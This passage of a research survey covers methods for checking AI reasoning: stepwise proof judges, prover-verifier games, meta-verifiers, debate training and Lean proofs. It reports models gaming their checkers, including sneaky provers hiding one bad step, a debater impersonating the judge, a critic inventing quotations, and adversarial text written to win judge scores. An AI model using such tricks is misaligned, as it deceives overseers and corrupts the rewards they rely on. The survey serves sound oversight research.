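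Suppose one list contains ax = ay and the next contains x = y, with "divide both sides by a" as the justification. Dividing by a is allowed only if a is not 0, so the judge should reject the step unless that condition appears earlier in the list. A reader of ordinary prose might assume the condition without noticing that the author never stated it.

Different judges handle the three types of justification. For example, one recalculates every computation, while another looks up whether a cited theorem exists and applies. A separate judge checks that the first list contains only what the problem states. Strict judges reject a lot of harmless shorthand, so a filter overrules a rejection if every objection in it is pedantic. If a standard convention has a published source, the system can also add it as an explicit premise, which might have let the proof that assumed linearity pass. If a check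 still fails, the models may revise the proof or the answer a limited number of times before the system declines to certify it.

Saldivar and Slivinski tested Theoria on 185 problems from a cleaned-up version of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Theoria certified 105 answers, of which 96 matched the answer key (91.4 percent). Without any checking, the model that answered the questions was right on 155 of the 185 (83.8 percent), including 58 of the 80 problems that Theoria declined. The certified answers were therefore somewhat more reliable than the model's unchecked answers, but Theoria declined more than a third of the problems the model could solve.

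Some of the nine mismatches may come from errors in the answer key. A panel of four AI judges consistently favoured Theoria's answer on two and the key's on one, and reached no consistent verdict on the other six.

Judges that read the whole answer did just as well as Theoria on these problems. Saldivar and Slivinski had Claude Opus and GPT-5.5 score every answer, then took each model's 105 highest-scoring ones. Opus's set had 97 correct answers and GPT-5.5's had 98. When they told Opus to abstain unless it was highly confident, it certified 148 answers, of which 134 were correct. That is 38 more correct answers and 5 more wrong ones than Theoria certified, which many users would consider a good trade. Saldivar and Slivinski acknowledge that precision alone does not justify their method.

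The researchers argue instead that the methods fail on different problems, so combining them helps. Of the 77 answers that both Theoria and Opus certified, 74 were correct (96 percent). But Theoria and Opus each shared four errors with GPT-5.5, so some of the benefit may come from adding a second model rather than a second format.

### Why hidden premises were easier to catch

Theoria had a clearer advantage on errors that the researchers planted, one in each of 95 machine-generated proofs from 15 fields. GPT-5.5 judged the proofs both ways, with web search in each case.

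| Planted error | Proofs | Caught step by step | Caught by reading the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden premise | 32 | 29 | 20 |
| Invented citation | 20 | 20 | 18 |
| Arithmetic error | 20 | 19 | 19 |
| Misapplied theorem | 14 | 13 | 13 |
| Circular reasoning | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| All | 95 | 90 (94.7%) | 79 (83.2%) |

Nine of the 11 additional catches were hidden premises. Saldivar and Slivinski had predicted that Theoria's format would help catch hidden premises and invented citations, but not arithmetic errors or misapplied theorems. A wrong sum is visible in either format, and deciding whether a theorem's conditions hold takes the same knowledge in both. But someone reading prose can catch a hidden premise only by noticing that something is missing. In Theoria's format, the premise either appears as a new line that no justification covers, or is absent from the list when a step needs it.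 The judge can find either problem by looking at one step. Ought's human judges, who read ordinary prose, often missed such gaps.

The experiment does not show that the format alone made the difference, because the step judges also had specialized instructions and examined every step separately, while the other judge read each proof once. There is also little evidence about false alarms. In a smaller test with six sound proofs, neither method ended up rejecting any, but a checker that wrongly rejected 39 percent of sound proofs would still have about a 5 percent chance of passing all six.

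The format can miss errors of interpretation. If the first list has "at least" in place of "at most" and the judge of that list does not notice, every later step can still be valid. A word can also change its meaning over several steps without any single step looking wrong, as "the iceberg" did in the OpenAI trials.

Some subjects also fit the format poorly. On 65 graduate-level science questions, Theoria certified 34 answers, of which 33 were right. It certified only 7 of 22 answers in organic chemistry, where arguments about how to make a molecule are hard to write as licensed steps.

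### How much of the argument the judge should see

Each of Theoria's judges rules on a single step but is given the full proof as context. Fang and colleagues treat the amount of context as a separate choice from the size of the steps. A judge can rule on one line or a whole paragraph, and it can be given only the premises the step needs or everything that came before.

The researchers tested the narrowest setting, in which a model sees one step at a time, on triangles of numbers. A program writes a row of four-digit numbers, adds each pair of neighbours to make the next row, and continues until one number is left. Eight starting numbers require 28 additions. The researchers changed one digit in about half of the triangles and tested models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. Each model's F1 score was the harmonic mean of the share of correct triangles it accepted and the share of faulty ones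 in which it named the first error. With eight starting numbers, the model with 72 billion parameters scored 49.5 when it read the whole triangle and 98.1 when it saw one addition at a time. The smallest model's score, with 7 billion parameters, rose from 51.5 to 70.7.

The instructions for reading the whole triangle had also told the models to examine each equation, and their written reasoning looked as if they had. Fang and colleagues conclude that this reasoning did not reflect real checking. An earlier paper, *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan et al., 2023), reported that a model's stated reasoning was a better guide to how it reached its answer when it handled sub-questions in separate contexts, though its answers were somewhat less accurate. That study examined how models answer questions rather than how they check reasoning,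 and a faithful explanation can still be wrong. Later work has used separate contexts for checking as well, and has increasingly used programs to check steps where possible.

Ordinary prose is harder to split into steps than a triangle of sums. The benchmark ProcessBench contains solutions written by language models, with human labels for the first error. Fang and colleagues had the model judge these solutions one paragraph at a time while seeing all earlier paragraphs. The results on olympiad problems were as follows.

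| Model | First error found, whole / by paragraph | Sound solutions accepted, whole / by paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 25.4% / 30.1% | 46.0% / 74.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 22.4% / 55.0% | 90.0% / 79.9% |
| Llama3.3-70B | 30.9% / 57.0% | 90.0% / 64.6% |

F1 rose for all three models, but it obscures a trade-off in the two larger ones, which found far more errors but also rejected more sound solutions. For Llama, the share of sound solutions it rejected rose from 10 to 35 percent. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much trouble a false alarm causes the overseer.

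Fang and colleagues also compared their method with PARC, which tries to extract only the premises that each step needs. On the benchmark's MATH problems, Qwen2.5-32B found the first error in 61.4 percent of faulty solutions with their method and 53.9 percent with PARC. It also accepted slightly more of the sound solutions with their method. This suggests that in prose a missing premise does more harm than extra text. The evidence is modest because the PARC figures came from its authors' public replies to reviewers rather than a new run under the same conditions. The two main experiments also changed the task, the step size and the context together, so they cannot show how much each mattered.

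### Proof states and formal evidence

Wang and colleagues use Lean to check individual steps without translating the entire proof. Their system, FaithSieve, rewrites a proof as a tree of states, each with the assumptions available at that point and the goal still to prove. If the proof splits into odd and even values of m, for example, the tree gets one branch that assumes m is odd and another that assumes it is even. A model then picks out suspicious steps and turns each into a precise claim, such as "these cases cover every possibility". If the claim is pure arithmetic, a program checks it by calculation. Otherwise, the system writes it in Lean, checks whether the Lean version means the same thing, and tries to prove either the claim or its negation.

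One proof concluded that a = 4/3 from the equations 12a − 2b = 20 and 9a + b = 14. FaithSieve exposed the error by stating the negation in Lean and proving it. Wang and colleagues then give the correct value as 4/5, but the equations give 8/5. Lean had not checked the value in their explanation, because it had proved only that a is not 4/3.

The main tests used GPT-4o's attempts at correct proofs. Doctoral students in mathematics marked the first error, if any, in each proof. In the table below, "right verdict" means the checker accepted a sound proof or named the first faulty step in a flawed one. Both methods used GPT-5.4.

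| Proofs and method | Right verdict | Sound proofs rejected | Faulty proofs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad, direct reading | 72.3% | 33 of 153 | 8 of 197 |
| Olympiad, FaithSieve | 81.4% | 14 of 153 | 8 of 197 |
| University, direct reading | 75.0% | 22 of 130 | 4 of 70 |
| University, FaithSieve | 84.5% | 9 of 130 | 6 of 70 |

FaithSieve more than halved the false alarms but did not reduce the misses. The larger models in Fang and colleagues' test showed the reverse pattern when they read by paragraph. One likely reason is that a formal proof can confirm a step that a model wrongly doubted. For an overseer mainly worried about accepting bad arguments, the improvement is less useful than the overall scores suggest.

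Removing parts of the system showed that formal evidence can mislead, and that a Lean proof of the wrong statement can be worse than no Lean proof. GPT-5.4 scored 72.3 percent on the olympiad proofs by simply reading them. It scored 60.9 percent when Wang and colleagues applied the system to the original coarse steps rather than the smaller ones, and 70.9 percent when they relaxed the test of whether the Lean statement matched the claim.

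Even at full strength, that test is weak. Experts reviewed 135 Lean statements and found 20 that did not match the original claim, and the system had accepted 13 of these. Some had extra assumptions, and others were trivially true. The scan for suspicious steps did better in a separate audit, flagging the first error for closer inspection in 23 of 25 faulty proofs.

FaithSieve used about 137 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as a single direct reading by GPT-5.4. To test whether another method with a similarly large token budget would do as well, Wang and colleagues had the smaller model Qwen3.5-9B judge each of 200 reasoning puzzles 241 times and took the most common verdict. This used about as much compute as FaithSieve did with the same model. The repeated readings got 51 percent right and FaithSieve 61 percent. Repetition can correct random slips, but on 90 of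 the puzzles the model gave the same verdict all 241 times, so taking the most common verdict could not correct any mistakes there.

### Solvers for some steps, models for others

Many arguments outside pure mathematics contain some steps that a program can check and others that it cannot. *VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) translates an argument into a small programming language that separates the two kinds of step. A program runs the calculations and checks that no step relies on a later one. A model judges deductions one at a time from their stated premises, and at the end judges whether the conclusion follows from the steps.

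The translator might omit a condition that the argument violates. To prevent this, another model call lists the problem's conditions before receiving the argument. If the checker finds an error, it reports its location, and the original model tries again, for up to five rounds.

In the cleanest comparison, the same model, Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking, wrote and checked the arguments. VeryTrace raised its success rate at planning a robot's route from 60.3 to 89.3 percent, compared with 70.0 percent when the model revised its work by asking itself verification questions. On 30 competition mathematics problems, its correct answers rose from 25 to 27. On puzzles about family relationships, VeryTrace reached 70.0 percent and the self-questioning method 70.3. Those puzzles involve little calculation, so the program could add little.

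*LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a logic solver to check whether each conclusion follows from its premises, and a model to judge whether the premises are acceptable. The premises may include unstated background facts, such as "a father is a parent". One weakness is that a false background fact can make a bad conclusion follow logically. The system also checks that the premises do not contradict each other, since anything follows from a contradiction.

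With LogicTrack, a model goes back and rewrites any step that scores too low while it is still reasoning. Across eight benchmarks, this raised GPT-4o-mini's average accuracy from 70.7 to 78.5 percent. On questions about tax law, its accuracy rose from 60.3 to 73.2 percent, and the share of steps the solver could not verify fell from 32.6 to 10.8 percent. But for Gemini 2.5, the unverified share on the same questions rose from 55.0 to 68.4 percent.

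These results measure whether answers improve, not how well the checker catches errors. A system that lets a model try again can improve its answers even if the checker misses many faulty steps. The fall in LogicTrack's unverified steps also follows partly from its design, because the system keeps requesting new steps when old ones fail the solver's test.

### Requiring a reason for the verdict

A judge can reject a faulty proof for the wrong reason, and if half the proofs in a test are faulty, guessing gets half the verdicts right. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) reduces both problems by requiring models to justify every verdict in a form that a program can check. One of its tasks contains 200 proofs in which each step rewrites part of an expression using one or two listed equations. The symbols have no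 meaning, so a model cannot rely on remembered mathematics. The researchers planted a single error in about half the proofs, either changing the result of a step or citing the wrong equation.

Suppose equation E1 is f(X) = g(X, b), and a proof step cites E1 to rewrite h(f(c)) as h(g(b, c)). The correct result is h(g(c, b)). To reject the proof with a full explanation, a model must identify this as the first faulty step and give the equation, the position of the error, the expected result and the actual result. If the planted error is a wrong citation, the model must name the equations that would justify the step. To accept a sound proof, it must give the details of every replacement in every step. Arkoudas and Batzoglou report that the task's difficulty depended on how much explanation they asked for.

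Their wider set of tests also supports judging steps in isolation. Models often wrote proofs with local errors that they rejected when shown the same inferences separately. A separate check can catch such errors even if the checker is no more capable than the model that wrote the proof, but not errors that the model would not recognize in any context.

Another of their tasks shows why an overseer must limit the size of each proof step. Models had to write proofs in which each step named the earlier statements it followed from, and a program checked that the step did follow. At first, OpenAI models tried to submit one-line proofs that derived the goal from all the premises at once. These were logically valid but explained nothing. The researchers then allowed at most five statements per step.

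### Planted errors, natural errors and small checkers

Planted errors make it easy to score a checker, because the researchers know where the errors are. However, planted errors may be unlike the mistakes that models make on their own. Natural errors avoid that problem, but people have to find and label them, or use the final answer as a rough guide to whether the reasoning is correct.

| Test | Errors | Checker and author |
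|---|---|---|
| Theoria, 185 problems | Natural | Claude Opus judged a web-assisted model |
| Theoria, 95 proofs | Planted | GPT-5.5 judged machine-generated proofs |
| Number triangles | Planted | Qwen2.5 models judged a program's sums |
| ProcessBench | Natural | Small and mid-sized models judged language models' solutions |
| FaithSieve, main tests | Natural | GPT-5.4 or Qwen3.5-9B judged GPT-4o |
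| VeryTrace | Natural | Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking judged itself and two other models |
| LogicTrack | Natural | A solver and a model judged seven models |
| Equational proofs | Planted | 24 models judged machine-generated proofs |

None of these tests was designed to have a clearly weaker model check a stronger one. GPT-5.4 is much more capable than GPT-4o, and VeryTrace's checker was at least as good at mathematics as the models it judged. The ProcessBench scores combine solutions from different authors, so they do not separate out the cases where the checker was weaker.

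The most encouraging result for small checkers comes from FaithSieve's olympiad proofs. Qwen3.5-9B got 53.7 percent right when it read whole proofs and 71.1 percent when it judged the smaller steps without help from Lean. GPT-5.4 got 72.3 percent from whole proofs and gained only about one point from the smaller steps, so splitting may help most when the checker has trouble keeping track of an entire proof. But Qwen3.5-9B is newer than GPT-4o and may not be worse at mathematics. On the university proofs, even the full system raised Qwen3.5-9B's score only from 61.0 to 69.5 percent. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) instead identifies where smaller models fall short as judges of proofs and writes prompts to correct those weaknesses.

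The models that wrote the reasoning in these tests were also not optimized to exploit the checker. Saldivar and Slivinski acknowledge that they did not test Theoria against a model optimized to fool its judges. Developers could produce such a model unintentionally by using step verdicts as training rewards, because a model rewarded for every accepted step has an incentive to find bad steps that the checker accepts.

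## Training strong models to be checkable by weak ones

A checker that works well on finished arguments may fail as a source of training rewards. Suppose a weak checker accepts every correct solution and rejects ordinary mistakes, but accepts nine out of ten wrong solutions that open with a certain confident phrase. If only one solution in a thousand contains the phrase, the flaw hardly matters. In reinforcement learning, however, a model makes many attempts and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. If the model can solve 60 percent of the problems, its ordinary attempts score 0.6 on average, while attempts with the phrase average at least 0.9. Training will therefore tend to make the phrase common, an effect researchers call reward hacking.

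The same training can also make solutions clearer. If the checker rejects correct solutions because it cannot follow them, the model gets more reward by explaining them better.

### From rewarding answers to rewarding steps

The simplest reward depends only on the final answer. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (Chen, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes how earlier researchers moved away from it. Uesato and colleagues in 2022, and later Lightman and colleagues, observed models reaching correct answers through invalid arguments. Both groups trained process reward models, which score each step of a solution, and these improved accuracy on mathematics benchmarks. But people had to label each step, which is too expensive on a large scale. Math-Shepherd, a 2023 system, worked without human labels.

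Process reward models are also vulnerable to reward hacking. More recent methods try to prevent this by training the checker on deceptive solutions, testing the steps with a program, or adding a critic.

### Helpful and sneaky provers

The first of these approaches comes from *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), where legibility means how easily a reader can check a solution. The researchers first rewarded a model from the GPT-4 family only for correct answers to grade-school mathematics problems. Its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right. Human contractors had 45 seconds to judge each solution. The contractors made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on less heavily optimized ones, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier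 Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

To keep solutions legible, the team adapted a game that Anil and colleagues proposed in 2021. A small verifier first learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. A large prover then trains in two roles. In the helpful role, it is rewarded for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role, it is rewarded for incorrect solutions that convince the verifier. In the next round, a new verifier trains on a mixture that includes the latest sneaky solutions, so the prover has to find new ways to fool it.

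In an example from OpenAI, Shawna's father is five times her age, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Aliya is 3, so the father is 45. In round 1, the sneaky prover correctly worked out that Shawna was 9, but then wrote that 5 × 9 = 36. In round 3, it wrote that Shawna was 3 × 5 = 15 and her father 5 × 15 = 75. Both multiplications in round 3 are correct, but the first uses 5 where it should use 3. A calculator would catch the error in round 1 but miss the one in round 3, which a checker can find only by comparing the step with the problem.

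GPT-4's ratings of small portions of the sneaky solutions fit this example. The average validity rating rose from round to round, but the worst portion still scored very low. The prover had learned to surround one bad step with good ones. That makes an overall impression less reliable, but a checker that judges each portion separately could still find the flaw.

Later verifiers were harder to fool when the researchers attacked them with separately trained sneaky provers. A verifier trained with a hundredth of the prover's computing power resisted every attack after the first round of verifier training, at least within the 8,000 training steps the researchers allowed. A verifier trained with a thousandth remained vulnerable for several more rounds.

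The size of the verifier also affected the prover. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were illegible. When the two had equal computing power, the prover became strong but its solutions were hard to follow, and the verifier did not become more robust. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can predict the mistakes of a verifier very similar to itself, though they could not rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause.

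Contractors also judged the helpful prover's solutions more quickly and accurately in later rounds of training, even though no person had provided rewards. By the end, they did as well as on the starting model's solutions. They became worse at judging the sneaky solutions, but that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. When the researchers rewarded the prover for solutions that convinced the verifier, whether or not they were correct, they found no significant change in how well people judged its solutions, but that comparison had the same flaws.

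### What legibility costs

The helpful prover was less accurate than a model trained only for correct answers. OpenAI reports that its accuracy improved half as much as that model's. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report accuracies of 60 percent for the helpful prover and 80 percent for the other model. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax and suggest that it might come from making the model use the same text to solve a problem and to explain the solution.

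Kim and Lee used one model to solve the problem by any method and a separate model, the translator, to rewrite the solution so that a small verifier could check it. The translator plays both the helpful and the sneaky role. In the helpful role, it must keep the solver's answer even if that answer is wrong.

The solver got 57.0 percent of the test problems right, and 56.9 percent of the translated solutions were correct, while a single model trained to do both jobs got 22.3 percent. Part of this gap may exist because the single model had no room to reason before writing its proof, rather than because it did both jobs. The models were also small and old, with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 translating for a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier. The experiment didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check.

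The translation does not have to show how the solver reached its answer, because the training requires only that the final answers match. An overseer therefore cannot rely on it to learn why the model gave that answer, though this does not matter if the overseer only wants a sound argument for the answer.

### Steps that a solver can test

Chen, Zhou and Zhang's method, PRoSFI, replaces the learned verifier with a program. The model writes each step in ordinary language and as a structured record, which contains the step's identifier, the premises and earlier steps it uses, the rule it applies, and its conclusion in formal logic. For example, a record might list "Hattie volunteers" and "if Hattie volunteers, she is respected" as premises, and "Hattie is respected" as the conclusion. A solver then tests whether each conclusion follows from the listed premises. Each step must have fewer than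 five premises, a limit similar to the one Arkoudas and Batzoglou set.

The reward is 1 if the answer is correct and every step passes, 0.3 if the answer is correct but some step fails, and 0.1 if only the format is right. The researchers used a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and synthetic logic puzzles from ProverQA. A larger model judged whether the reasoning was sound. The figures below are for hard problems.

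| Reward | Correct answer | Correct answer and sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.0% | 9.0% |
| Final answer only | 91.3% | 22.0% |
| PRoSFI | 93.0% | 76.1% |

Rewarding only the answer taught the model to give correct answers that its reasoning mostly did not support. PRoSFI's step rewards removed much of this gap between correct answers and sound reasoning without lowering accuracy. On harder problems unlike those in training, the rate of sound reasoning rose from 11.9 percent with answer-only rewards to 56.1 percent with PRoSFI. On puzzles about eight people who each either always lie or always tell the truth, it rose from 47.9 to 80.9 percent.

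Asking for complete Lean proofs worked much less well. Few compiled, and those that did usually relied on a single general command that had little to do with the model's stated reasoning. A small model could produce the structured records because it only had to state each step's claim and could leave the rest to the solver.

The method's prompts stated the premises in formal language with numbered labels, so the model did not have to translate an ambiguous problem, as it would in most real tasks. The solver also checks only the formal records, which may omit claims made in the prose. The researchers acknowledge that an argument can therefore pass every formal test and still be unsound. A model could learn to keep its weakest claims out of the records.

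### Criticizing the criticism

Most mathematical proofs are written in prose that no solver can test. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model, the verifier, to judge such proofs. Human experts scored a set of proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound apart from minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fundamentally flawed). The verifier had to describe any problems in a proof and score it, and its reward was higher the closer its score was to the experts'.

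Under this reward, the verifier could earn full marks for giving a proof the same 0 as the experts, even if it had made up the mistake it described. The researchers therefore had experts rate the criticisms too, and trained a meta-verifier to judge whether the problems described were real and justified the score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so a correct score with an invented reason could earn nothing. The meta-verifier's average rating of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores stayed as accurate as before. Part of that rise may reflect the verifier learning to produce what the meta-verifier rates highly.

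The proof-writing model was trained in a similar way. It wrote a proof and then an assessment of that proof, with the proof counting for 0.76 of the reward and the assessment for 0.24. If the proof is flawed and deserves 0, the model receives 0.24 for correctly explaining the flaw and nothing for rating the proof as perfect. If the proof is perfect and the model rates it as perfect, it receives 1. Before this training, the model tended to rate its own proofs as correct even when the separate verifier easily found mistakes in them.

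As the proofs improved, their errors became harder for people to label. The system therefore collected many criticisms of each proof and had the meta-verifier vote on each one, since confirming a reported flaw is easier than finding it. If enough criticisms were confirmed, the proof received the lowest score they supported, and if none were, it was labelled sound. This process replaced all human labelling in the last two rounds of training, and the researchers report that its labels agreed well with expert judgments.

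The final model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Experts graded the proofs. On hard problems, the model revised a pool of proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping when one passed 64 separate checks. The problems it fully solved had a proof that passed all 64.

This success is little evidence that weaker overseers could check the proofs, because a single model both wrote and checked them in these runs. The labelling process also has a weakness relevant to obfuscated arguments. If no criticism identifies a proof's flaw, the proof enters the training data labelled as sound, and the next verifier learns to accept it.

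### When a critic helps a weak judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested whether debate produces more accurate verdicts that developers could use as rewards, but they did not train any models. One copy of a strong model proposed a solution and argued for it, and another decided whether to agree. A weaker judge then ruled on the solution. The baseline was consultancy, with the proposer free to choose its answer.

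The tasks were programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles. The last column shows the change in macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies correct and incorrect solutions.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Solved alone, debater / judge | Change with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% / 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% / 12.5% | +14.0 points |
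| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% / 28.8% | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% / 59.0% | +1.4 points (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% / 52.0% | −0.2 points (not significant) |

The first gain shrank to 7.3 points when the judge was given a simpler prompt. In the three pairings that improved, the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while they rejected about as many correct ones as before. Accepting fewer wrong solutions helps training more than rejecting fewer correct ones, because accepting a wrong solution teaches a model to produce more like it.

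The critic helped only when it was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what it said. In the two pairings that did not improve, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking when it had a critic. For gpt-oss-20B, the share of correct verdicts that involved real checking fell from 67–82 percent to 16–31 percent, and the model tended to summarize the critic's opinion as testimony. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) added a mathematics test and again found that debate helps when the judge is above a certain level of ability.

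Further rebuttals made no measurable difference. Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, so a developer who only wants a verdict could stop after it.

### Training through debate

Earlier attempts to train debaters used simpler tasks. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) used questions about short stories. Training raised a debater's win rate against other versions of itself from 31 to 67 percent. The skills it learned also helped it persuade a GPT-4o judge that was not used in training, and they helped more than the skills learned by models trained as consultants.

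In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a stronger model, of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, on difficult competition-style mathematics. The model played both Alice, who solved the problem, and Bob, who criticized her solution. A smaller model that the researchers never updated, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether Alice's final answer was correct. It gave eight independent verdicts, and if six favoured Alice, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure the results.

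In the baseline, the judge saw Alice's solution without any criticism. Her rewards kept rising, but her accuracy peaked and then fell. She learned to use authoritative language, declare problems flawed, and insert comments that impersonated the judge or Bob. Impersonation appeared in about 90 percent of her solutions by 30 percent through training, and in almost all of them by 60 percent. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

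With Bob in the game, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and Alice's accuracy did not collapse. Her accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent for the baseline and 77.3 percent for a model trained on the true answers, so debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between those two. The stability matters more than the small gain of two points, because a developer without an answer key would not know when to stop training the baseline before its accuracy declined.

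In the debate, accuracy levelled off about 40 percent of the way through training, and the researchers do not know why it stayed below that of the model trained on true answers. In early trials without a word limit, Bob's criticisms grew long, and he won almost every debate by exploiting the judge's preference for longer text. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but leave little room to explain a subtle error. Even with a limit, Bob learned to nitpick and almost never conceded, despite instructions to confirm correct solutions. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably teaches players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They also describe concurrent work in which a critic learned to win with spurious criticisms, even as the other player's solutions became more accurate.

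When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, Bob began to bluff, for example by inventing quotations from Alice's solution. Letting Alice reply made up for much of the judge's weakness. Replies had not helped the normal judge, and they had not helped in Elasky and colleagues' tests either.

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, reached partly similar conclusions in 2026 using a substitute for training that needs less compute. It generated many solutions to each question and selected those the judge scored highest. On programming problems, stronger selection made the chosen solutions less accurate when the judge worked alone. Adding a critic corrected this, but also selecting the most effective criticisms made little difference. The main tests covered only 28 questions, and this method cannot reveal tricks that a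 model would discover only through long training.

Kenton and colleagues had Alice write short numbered steps, without Bob, hoping the judge would find them easier to check. Alice's accuracy peaked lower than in the baseline and then fell faster. The researchers suspect that the format took effort away from the mathematics. The judge still gave one verdict on the final answer, whereas in PRoSFI a solver tested every step and the reward depended on the results. Splitting an argument into steps seems to offer little protection if nobody has to check each step separately.

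### When nobody knows the answer

Most of these experiments used problems with known answers, but not always for the same purpose. Prover-verifier games need the answers during training to decide which solutions count as helpful and which as sneaky. PRoSFI needs them for its rewards, and Shao and colleagues needed expert scores to get started. Only the debate training could run unchanged on a task without an answer key, though the researchers still used known answers to see that the word limits had worked. Someone who used the same method to train a model on research proposals could see which side was winning the debates, but not whether the proposals were getting better.

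Failures on mathematics problems are probably more informative than successes. A weak judge that a model can fool about mathematics is unlikely to do better on policy or research strategy, where a persuasive error is harder to tell from a good argument. For the same reason, success on mathematics may not carry over. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) provides some direct evidence from tasks without checkable answers. Models trained with judges that reason before scoring earned high marks from a separate, stronger judge by learning to write adversarial text. That text also scored well on Arena-Hard, a widely used benchmark graded by a model. Without an independent check, the developers could have mistaken these scores for real improvement.

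Judging only the final answer also made the judge's task harder in Kenton and colleagues' debates. If Bob finds a real mistake in Alice's reasoning, her answer may still be right, so the judge has to work out the answer for itself. A judge of proofs could reject the faulty step without working out the answer.

Developers might instead train a model on problems with known answers and hope that it writes as clearly about everything else. Kirchner and colleagues expect this to work better if the training covers many subjects, but they tested only one set of grade-school problems. A model might also learn to be clear and correct where its training could detect errors, and merely persuasive elsewhere. A test on problems with known answers would reveal this only if the model could not tell that the answers were known.

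## Computer-checked proofs, from human projects to AI-written ones

Learning to persuade judges does not help a model get a proof accepted by a proof assistant. In 2026, AI systems used proof assistants to formalize some of the longest arguments in mathematics, with dozens of agents each working on small pieces.

### What the kernel checks

The theorem that Bastounis and colleagues used as a test case, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1, has a five-line proof in Lean:

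```lean
theorem p_nonneg (x : ℝ) (hx : -1 ≤ x) : 0 ≤ x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 := by
  have factored : x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x - 1)^2 * (x + 1) := by ring
  have square : 0 ≤ (x - 1)^2 := sq_nonneg (x - 1)
  have shifted : 0 ≤ x + 1 := by linarith
  rw [factored]; exact mul_nonneg square shifted
```

The first line states the theorem and gives the name `hx` to the assumption that x ≥ −1. Each `have` introduces a named intermediate claim, and the reason for it comes after the `:=`. The last line replaces the polynomial with its factored form and multiplies the two nonnegative numbers.

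A larger program first translates these lines into a term, a long expression in Lean's most basic language, and the kernel receives only the term. Every term has a type, such as "real number" or "function from numbers to numbers". In Lean, a statement is also a type, and a proof of the statement is a term of that type. For example, `mul_nonneg` is a function that takes a proof that a is not negative and a proof that b is not negative, and returns a proof that ab is not negative. The kernel checks that `square` and `shifted` have the types this function requires, and that the output has the type the theorem states. This is Hilbert's rule in a new form. If f turns any proof of A into a proof of B, and p is a proof of A, then f applied to p is a proof of B.

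The words `ring` and `linarith` call tactics, programs that search for routine proofs. Tactics are long and complicated, and some have bugs, but they only produce terms for the kernel to check. If someone put the faulty factorization (x − 1)(x + 1)² in the second line, `ring` would find no proof. If a bug made it produce an invalid proof, the kernel would reject the term because its type would be wrong. Users therefore have to trust the kernel but not the tactics, the author or an AI that wrote the file. The kernel can have bugs too, which is one reason to check important proofs with a second, independently written kernel. Buzzard's post on Xena mentions one such bug, which Lean's developers have written up.

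Lean also lets an author write `sorry` in place of a reason. It then accepts the claim provisionally and marks the result as incomplete. With `sorry` in place of `by ring`, Lean would confirm that the theorem follows if the factorization is right. A team can therefore check that the pieces of a proof fit together before anyone has proved them.

### Plans that let people work on one piece

The first large projects took people years. In mathematics, a group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. In 1963, Walter Feit and John Thompson proved in 255 pages that every finite group with an odd number of elements is solvable, meaning it breaks down entirely into the simplest kind of group. A team led by Georges Gonthier spent more than six years formalizing the proof, according to Microsoft's *Theorem Proof Gains Acclaim*. According to *A constructive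 ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (2026), they used Rocq, then called Coq, and finished in 2012.

In 2003, Hales announced a project to check his proof of the Kepler conjecture, and he finished it with many collaborators in 2014. He wrote a book-length plan of the proof for them to work from. He now lists the result beside other formalized theorems such as the four-colour theorem.

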